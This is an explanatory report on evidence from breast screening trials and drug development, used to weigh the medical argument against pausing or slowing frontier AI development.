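# AI in radiology and drug design, and what its benefits imply for pausing or slowing AI development

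## How scans are read, how drugs are developed, and how both enter the debate about pausing AI

Radiologists, who diagnose disease from X-rays and other images of the body, use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark suspicious spots on a scan or score how likely the scan is to show cancer. Chemists and biologists who design drugs use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, propose new molecules that might treat disease, and estimate which of them will be toxic.

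These uses have become part of a political argument over whether to pause or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to do so because they think these systems are dangerous and, in the extreme case, could threaten humanity's survival. Their opponents reply that the delay would harm sick people. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how radiologists work, how researchers test medical technologies, how drugs reach patients, and what each kind of AI does.

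### Reading and screening

Reading a scan means looking at it and judging what it shows. *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology* summarises a model of this process by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody. In this model, the radiologist first forms an overall impression at a glance, which expectations can influence, then inspects particular spots more closely and finally decides what they mean. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of errors occur because the radiologist fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, and the rest occur because the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges it. Software that marks spots on a scan mainly helps prevent the first kind of error.

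A reading is an expert opinion based on the scan, earlier images and the patient's history. *Errors in Radiology* stresses that this opinion cannot replace the definitive diagnosis, which comes from laboratory tests such as examining a tissue sample.

Screening means looking for a disease in people who have no symptoms of it. Breast screening programmes regularly invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to try to find cancer early. Few of the women have cancer, so a programme has to screen many women to prevent a few deaths from it, as *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* points out. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) described the English programme in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Readers went through mammograms in batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break, at about two women a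 minute. For every 1,000 women, they recalled about 40 for further tests, of whom just under 8 had cancer and 32 were healthy.

Two measures describe how well a reader or a machine does this job. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The counts in this table are invented, for a round of 10,000 women:

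| | Recalled for tests | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Women without cancer | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and specificity is 9,603 out of 9,900, or 97%. Yet only 80 of the 377 recalled women, about one in five, have cancer, because women without cancer outnumber those with it 99 to 1. For the same reason, a one-point change in specificity affects 99 women, while a one-point change in sensitivity affects one. A tool that found five more cancers but lowered specificity by one point would send 99 more healthy women for tests, which can cause anxiety and sometimes lead to invasive procedures.

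In real screening, programmes only learn who the 20 missed women are later, through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of what readers missed, since some of these tumours only grew after the mammogram. It is still useful because detection rates alone can mislead. A tool can raise the detection rate by finding more tumours that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, which leads to needless treatment. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore want any gain in detection to come with a matching fall in interval cancers.

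Much of Europe relies on double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram. Suppose each catches 70% of cancers and clears 98% of healthy women, their mistakes are independent, and the programme recalls every woman either of them flags. Both miss a given cancer 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so sensitivity rises to 91%. Both clear a given healthy woman 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% of the time, so specificity falls by two points. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the true gain in sensitivity is smaller. To limit the loss of specificity, a European Commission guideline describes having a third reader arbitrate disagreements or having the two readers discuss the case until they agree.

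Double reading takes twice the expert time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, just as new guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. AI might help these programmes find more cancers, or find as many with fewer human readings. Researchers need a different trial to establish each benefit.

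### What a trial can show

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the new method or the old one. With enough participants, the two groups are alike in everything else, so a difference in outcome larger than chance would produce is the effect of the method. Most trials are superiority trials. In these, researchers start by assuming that both methods work equally well, and they reject that assumption if their data would be very improbable under it, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains.

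Because cancer is rare among screened women, such a trial has to be very large. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues wanted to know whether readers would find more cancers if the second reader went through each batch in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired when they reached the same women's scans. They calculated that they needed about 1.1 million women for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers found per 1,000 women.

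A non-inferiority trial suits a new method that has some other advantage, such as lower cost or less work, and so only needs results that are not much worse than the existing method's. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) describes the procedure. Before the trial, the researchers fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new method counts as non-inferior only if every loss in that interval is smaller than the margin.

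If the margin is 10%, a treatment that comes out 3% worse, with an interval from 15% worse to 9% better, fails because it could be as much as 15% worse. A treatment with an interval from 7% worse to 1% worse passes, even though the trial has shown that it is worse. This happened in TARGIT-A, a trial of a shorter form of radiotherapy for breast cancer. Within five years, the cancer came back in the same breast in 2.33% of patients on the new treatment and 1.02% of patients on the old one. The difference was statistically significant, but the new treatment was still non-inferior because the researchers had set the margin at 2.5 percentage points.

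A "non-inferior" method may be better than the standard one, equal to it, or worse by less than a chosen margin. Researchers cannot claim non-inferiority merely because they found no significant difference, since a small trial may miss a large difference. Cuzick and Sasieni add that when participants do not get the treatment they were randomly assigned, the two groups become more alike, which makes non-inferiority easier to declare. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that AI-supported breast screening in Sweden had a non-inferior rate of interval cancers, with a margin of 20%.

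### From target to approved drug

Most drugs work by binding to a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity the drug changes. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes the usual path. Researchers first look for genetic or biochemical evidence that links a target to the disease, then check that acting on the target would help. Next they search for "hits", molecules that bind to the target, by testing large collections in the laboratory or screening them on a computer. Chemists improve the best hits over many rounds so that the molecule binds tightly to the target and to little else, dissolves, reaches the right tissue and does not poison the patient. Researchers test the resulting candidate in cells and animals before they give it to people.

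In the United States the developer then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before human trials begin. The table combines the trial phases described in the FDA's *Step 3* with average durations from a textbook chapter by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

| Stage | Main purpose | Participants | Length of a study (FDA) | Average time in the stage (RAPS) |
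|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | Side effects and first signs of effect | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Review | Decision on approval | None | Not applicable | 1.3 years |

The averages add up to 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval. They are longer than the studies themselves, presumably because a phase also includes planning, recruitment, analysis and sometimes more than one study. Other estimates are shorter. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives four to seven years for all three phases, after about six years of discovery and two to three of preclinical tests. *Human organoids* gives 10 to 15 years for the whole process, at a cost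 of up to 2 billion dollars.

According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1 and about 33% of those move on from phase 2, so fewer than one in four drugs that enter human trials reach phase 3.

AI can be used at several points in drug development. Software that finds a target or designs a molecule shortens the years of work before phase 1. It saves time in later stages only indirectly, if better candidates fail less often or show their effect sooner. Current rules still require years of human trials, however quickly a molecule was designed.

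### Kinds of AI, and kinds of halt

A specialised model is an AI system trained for one kind of task, such as scoring mammograms or predicting protein structures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction and excludes narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, from its scope. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Most of the worry about catastrophe concerns these models and a possible successor, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

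The line does not separate medical AI from the rest, because general-purpose systems already have useful applications in healthcare and scientific research, and developers often adapt them to a single field, as Bengio and colleagues note. People who say that AI will cure cancer may therefore mean quite different systems. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) gives three examples. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is thinking of tools like AlphaFold, his company's specialised model for protein structures. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on models training better models until one is capable enough to solve the problem.

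"Pause" is just as loose a word. It means halting some defined part of AI development, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A slowdown reduces the pace without a halt, for instance by requiring each new model to wait for safety tests. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one company could declare alone. The company would stop training frontier models, and perhaps also stop smaller experiments on making models more capable. Its staff would move to products and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and training would resume if other companies did not follow. Hospitals' mammogram software and existing chatbots would keep running. A law could reach much further, or it could exempt some kinds of AI.

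### The argument for continued development

The medical case against a pause is simple to state. Tristan Harris, who disagrees with it, put it this way in a podcast episode, the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*: if AI really can cure cancer, then anyone who wants to slow it down is in effect letting people die. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The medical benefit of AI is real.
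2. That benefit depends on the AI development that a pause would stop.
3. Delay loses lives that nothing else would save.
4. That loss outweighs the risk that a pause would avoid.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so a critic needs to reject only one. Trials, experiments, drugs now in human testing, forecasts, a formal model and the texts of proposed laws each help test at least one premise.

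Researchers can measure the benefits of AI tools that doctors and chemists already use, but they have to predict the benefits of future tools, and the predictions vary widely. In the comments on *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that hundreds of millions of artificial researchers would advance medicine by a century, arguing that human trials and manufacturing slow progress more than a lack of researchers does. Another replied that medicine could advance that far despite such bottlenecks.

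Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute and Harris's guest in the episode, disputes the link between today's benefits and the development of superintelligence. Javorsky argues that progress in medicine comes from scientists who build models for specific problems using carefully curated data, and that companies then present this progress as evidence for a very different project. Anyone defending the link has to show that frontier models add something specialised models cannot, or that a pause would stop the specialised models too.

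Javorsky also argues that the lives in question could be saved in other ways. Javorsky cites figures showing that companies were set to spend more than $540 billion on the race to superintelligence in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion for the US National Cancer Institute. Some of that money might save patients sooner if it went to laboratories and data collection, though a pause might not redirect it there.

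Weighing the lives a pause would lose against those it might save is partly arithmetic. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, that a pause would delay this by two years (the pause itself could be shorter or longer), and that other research would save half of these people anyway. The delay would then lose 10 million × 0.1 × 2 × 0.5, or one million lives. Now suppose that the pause also lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. Lowering it by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, far more than the delay loses, but lowering it by a hundredth of a point would save 800,000, which is fewer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a much fuller model of this trade-off. The answer also depends on whose interests count. These sums take a person-affecting view,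 which considers only people who already exist, while those who also count future generations give extinction far more weight.

The case for a pause also depends heavily on whether it would ever end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would break investment momentum that would be hard to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely because people would not forget about such a promising technology, and considers the stakes of stopping too much "minuscule" compared with those of stopping too little.

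## The Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Kristina Lång of Lund University led it at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, finds that breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit among tasks in which software flags findings for a doctor, because both have had randomised trials.

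MASAI used Transpara, a specialised AI model from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Frontier models did not contribute to the result. Whether a pause on AI development would cover software like Transpara depends on how the pause is worded.

### How the AI and the radiologists divided the work

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram every 18 to 24 months. Of the 106,106 women who came to the four sites, only 172 declined to take part in the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer assigned each examination to one of the two groups once the X-rays were ready. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

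In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, so a 10 meant that an examination was among the more suspicious, not that the woman probably had cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Readers saw the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only after going through the images themselves. This order leaves some room for independent judgement and may limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

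The software put an extra flag on roughly the top 1% of examinations. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women flagged this way unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they often overruled the software and recalled only 38.9% of them.

In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Readers in both groups could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Sixteen radiologists did all the reading and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

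### Less reading and more cancers found

The table combines the counts from Hernström and colleagues with the later results from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
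| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, largely because the trial's design gave most examinations only one reading. The 3,800 examinations (7.2%) that scored 10 needed a second reader, as did another 368 that got no score, mostly because the software failed. One reading for every woman plus a second for these two sets makes about 57,200 readings. The remaining 4,000 or so match two readings for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings. The researchers did not report how long each reading took, so the 44% does not measure time saved.

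Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, 29% more than the 5.0 found without it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 9% to 51%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The number of false alarms barely changed.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that fewer readings found more cancers because the AI gave radiologists useful information. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 knows that cancer is much more common among such examinations and looks harder, while a low score makes radiologists less inclined to recall a woman over a doubtful shadow. The marks draw attention to spots that the reader might have overlooked. MASAI tested the scores and marks together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Two earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used AI in other ways, found only 4–5% more cancers, which suggests that the choice of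 software and the way radiologists use it matter a great deal.

The increase also grew during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a rise of about 20% that was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and perhaps began to trust it more. Some of the change could also be due to chance.

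### What the trial showed about interval cancers

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers chose the trial's size on that basis. For women with no further screening due, they counted interval cancers for two years after the last screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If a single reader with AI missed dangerous tumours that a second reader would have caught, more interval cancers should follow.

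The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The non-inferiority margin was 20%, which at the control group's rate allowed about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women.

The counts are enough to reconstruct that interval. When an outcome is rare and the two groups are similar in size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15. Moving 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.88 and converting back gives 0.65 and 1.18.

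The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. Fewer than 1% of women received the other group's kind of reading, so this mixing did little to make non-inferiority easier to show. But the confidence interval also includes 1.00, which means no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a reduction of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer.

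The trial has not established that AI causes any reduction in interval cancers, but much of the coverage presented the result as a 12% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, which correctly describes what happened in the trial. A news report, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, went further, saying that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the reduction clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper that favours AI-supported reading, correctly calls the 12% nonsignificant.

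The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 38 were larger than 20 millimetres, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. The difference in aggressive subtypes is larger, but the same calculation as above gives its ratio an interval of about 0.5 to 1.1, so it too could be due to chance.

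### Rebuilding the sensitivities

Nobody can count every tumour present on the day of a mammogram, so the usual way to calculate sensitivity is to count the cancers found at screening and add the interval cancers as those that screening missed:

- With AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5%
- Without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8%

Both sensitivities match the published figures, and the difference between them is statistically significant (p = 0.031). In the AI group, 772 of the 52,623 women without a diagnosed cancer had false alarms (1.5%), which gives a specificity of 98.5%. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, where normal tissue looks white on a mammogram just as tumours do, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

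Sensitivity could rise significantly without a significant fall in interval cancers because the denominators differ between the two groups. Every extra cancer that radiologists find at screening counts as a success in this formula, even if it would have caused no symptoms for ten years. If both groups had had 355 cancers that would come to light within two years, and AI-supported reading had missed 82 of them, it would have caught 273, a sensitivity of 76.9%. On that stricter measure the gain is about 3 percentage points instead of nearly 7, and it comes entirely from the uncertain difference of 11 interval cancers.

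### Why 76 more detections came with only 11 fewer interval cancers

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group over the whole period. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of tumours at the start. Chance may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two totals is about 1.02 to 1.36. The control group therefore probably had a similar number of extra tumours that were not diagnosed, either at screening or as interval cancers.

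Some of these tumours were probably growing slowly enough that radiologists would have found them anyway at the next screening, which these counts leave out. For these women, AI brought the diagnosis forward by perhaps two years, which may allow milder treatment and sometimes save a life. Others may be overdiagnoses, harmless tumours that doctors treat because they usually cannot tell them from dangerous ones.

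The types of cancer give some clues. "In situ" cancers have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and some never will. Among invasive cancers, the luminal A subtype usually has the best outlook, and the other subtypes are more likely to turn up as interval cancers. Adding the two papers' counts together gives this picture, with the in situ interval cancers worked out by subtraction:

| | Found at screening (AI / standard) | Interval cancers (AI / standard) | Total (AI / standard) |
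|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |
| Invasive | 270 / 217 | 75 / 89 | 345 / 306 |
| Invasive, other than luminal A | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |
| Larger than 20 mm | 44 / 48 | 38 / 48 | 82 / 96 |

With AI, radiologists found 21 more cancers of the more aggressive subtypes at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards. The two groups' totals for these subtypes were therefore almost equal, as one would expect if AI caught dangerous tumours that would otherwise have become interval cancers. Nearly all of the surplus of 65 consists of 26 in situ cancers and 34 invasive cancers that were luminal A or could not be classified. For these cancers, both early detection and overdiagnosis are plausible explanations. The numbers are small, so this pattern is only suggestive.

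Hernström and colleagues argue that overdiagnosis is limited. Both groups had three cases of the least aggressive grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the main kind of in situ cancer. Of the 21 extra cases, 12 were of the highest grade, which is likely to become invasive, and nine were of intermediate grade. The European position paper also presents the extra cancers, most of them small and invasive, as a real benefit. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers, from 67 to 100, was in grade I, whose cells look the least abnormal and usually grow slowly. Some of the women with these cancers may never have needed treatment.

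Better reading of mammograms can also prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 of them, or 69%, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in retrospect. If the same share held in MASAI's control group, only about 29 of its 93 interval cancers were visible beforehand, and a fall of 11 would be a large part of the reduction that better reading could achieve.

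AI may pick up traces of cancer that people cannot see. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 45% of mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. But a high score does not show the radiologist a tumour, and someone still has to decide whether to recall the woman. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Several rival systems separate women with and without cancer about equally well, and the study suggests that the accuracy of AI on its own may be near a plateau. If so, further gains may depend more on how radiologists use the software than on improving it.

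Later screening rounds could help to separate early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI merely found 65 cancers sooner, the next rounds should find about 65 fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and fewer large ones. If most of the 65 were overdiagnosed, the AI group's total would stay higher. One round would not be enough to tell, because some slow tumours take many years to show. Many Swedish regions have also begun to use AI, according to Lund University. If radiologists use it on the control group, they will find harmless tumours there too, and the totals will converge even if overdiagnosis is common.

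Nobody has measured an effect on deaths, because two years is too short to do so. Lång wants studies of future screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness. The trial tested one AI product on one make of X-ray machine, with mostly experienced radiologists who recalled only about 2% of women. Results could differ in England, where about 4% are recalled.

### The German study of AI in routine use

PRAIM was a much larger study of AI in everyday screening in Germany. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* summarises its design. Twelve sites screened 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023, and radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. Two radiologists still judged each mammogram, whether or not they used AI.

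*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software with two functions. It labelled examinations that were normal with high confidence, so that radiologists could move through them quickly. As a safety net, it also alerted radiologists to look again when they had judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious.

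With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* adds that recalls fell from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000, and that the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 14.9% to 17.9%. The review reports a similar pattern in Denmark's national programme, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the reading workload fell by a third.

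PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women in the two groups, or how carefully radiologists read their scans, may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment missed. The study is still useful because it found higher detection in ordinary practice, at more sites than MASAI and with a different AI product. Higher detection does not show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

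### Using AI to choose who gets an MRI scan

Some tumours do not show on a mammogram, however well it is read. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds many of them, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used AI to select who should be offered an MRI scan. *The Lancet* published the trial's main results online on 30 November 2026.

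*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers ran a specialised model, AISmartDensity, on the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal screening results. The model estimated how likely each woman was to have a cancer that the mammogram had missed, and it put 4,555 of them (7.6%) at high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, which assigned them either to be offered an MRI scan on top of ordinary screening or to continue with ordinary screening alone.

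The researchers then followed the women for 27 months and counted late detections, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres, or cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 with it, or one late detection avoided for about every 47 women in the MRI group. Finding more harmless small tumours would raise MRI's detection rate, but it would not improve this outcome, which counts only late cancers.

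The effect is large, but it rests on few cases. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates correspond to about 17 women in one group and three in the other. The randomised comparison also tests the MRI scan rather than the AI's selection, since the AI had selected everyone in both groups. The evidence for the selection comes from the women the model rated as low risk. They had just under three late detections per 1,000, about a ninth of the rate among high-risk women without MRI.

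The usual alternative is to select women by breast density, as the earlier DENSE trial did. MRI reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000 women in DENSE and by 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI. This supports selection by AI, although the two trials studied different populations and a direct comparison would be stronger evidence. Like MASAI, ScreenTrustMRI has no results on deaths, and the researchers still have to study the costs. AISmartDensity is not yet approved for clinical use. Using it would also add work, because staff would have to perform and read the extra scans.

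### The British trial and the shortage of radiologists

Britain's EDITH trial is testing whether AI can replace one of the two readers. Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites. The Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, in *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), reports that the trial will include nearly 700,000 women and cost £11 million. British programmes invite women aged 50 to 71 every three years, so interval cancers have more time to appear than in Sweden.

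A trial as large as EDITH could settle some of the questions MASAI left open. If EDITH put half of the women in each group and found the same rates of interval cancer as MASAI, the ratio of the two rates would still be 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval would narrow to about 0.78 to 0.99, which would be barely enough to establish a reduction.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an earlier study in the National Health Service (NHS), evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, but the AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. These sensitivities are far below MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader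 cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold at which it flags a scan because the new mammograms differed too much from the old ones. A hospital that installs such a tool therefore has to keep checking it.

The shortage of radiologists is a major reason for interest in these tools. Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final paper, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still reads every scan. She said AI could free them for other work and perhaps shorten waiting times. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of the EDITH trial but warned that AI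 will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

A rough estimate supports the College's caution. More than two million British women attend screening each year, which means about four million readings. The English readers in the earlier study of reading order read two women's mammograms a minute, and at that pace four million readings take about 33,000 hours. Saving 32% of that would free about 11,000 hours, the working time of about seven full-time radiologists, or about 20 if each reading takes three times as long. That would help breast clinics, which depend on a small number of specialists, but would do little for the rest of radiology.

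Software could reduce radiologists' work further if they did not read the scans it rates as lowest risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That study applied the rule to past scans. Neither MASAI nor EDITH tests it, because a radiologist reads every woman's scans in both trials.

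## Experiments on radiologists working with AI

Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI, but other radiologists have done no better with accurate software than without it. When a person makes the final decision, the result depends on the model's accuracy and on how well that person combines its output with their own judgement.

### Computer-aided detection in the 2000s

American radiologists worked with an older technology, computer-aided detection (CAD). It marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether each spot needed further tests. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, after laboratory studies in which it marked a large share of the cancers on selected mammograms.

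*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how computer-aided detection (CAD) spread. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients. CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

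Studies of everyday practice found little benefit. When seven facilities in three US states adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and they performed about 20% more biopsies, yet the number of cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after). A larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that facilities that adopted CAD recalled slightly more women and had no gain in sensitivity.

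Lehman and colleagues' own study covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was about the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it concerns a subgroup. None of these studies randomly assigned women to CAD.

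False alarms explain part of the failure. Even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, which Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women and produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on that one mark and dismiss thousands of others. Missing marks also caused trouble in an earlier reader study, where radiologists were less likely to judge a visible tumour abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

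### An experiment with chest X-rays

Studies of everyday practice can show that software did not help, but not what went wrong in the radiologist's judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to find out. In it, 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, judged chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each possible finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

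The AI was CheXpert, a specialised model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Radiologists saw each X-ray in one of four ways: alone, with CheXpert's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which CheXpert had not been given.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists each judged 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions.
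- 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks before they saw a patient again.
- 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without AI and then judged them again with it.

The two smaller versions reveal how the same person changes their mind about the same patient.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Their main analysis covers two findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

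CheXpert was accurate enough to be useful. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that, given one patient with a finding and one without, it gives the patient with the finding a higher probability 85% of the time. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with CheXpert's had an AUC of 0.88, so the two estimates together contained more information than either alone.

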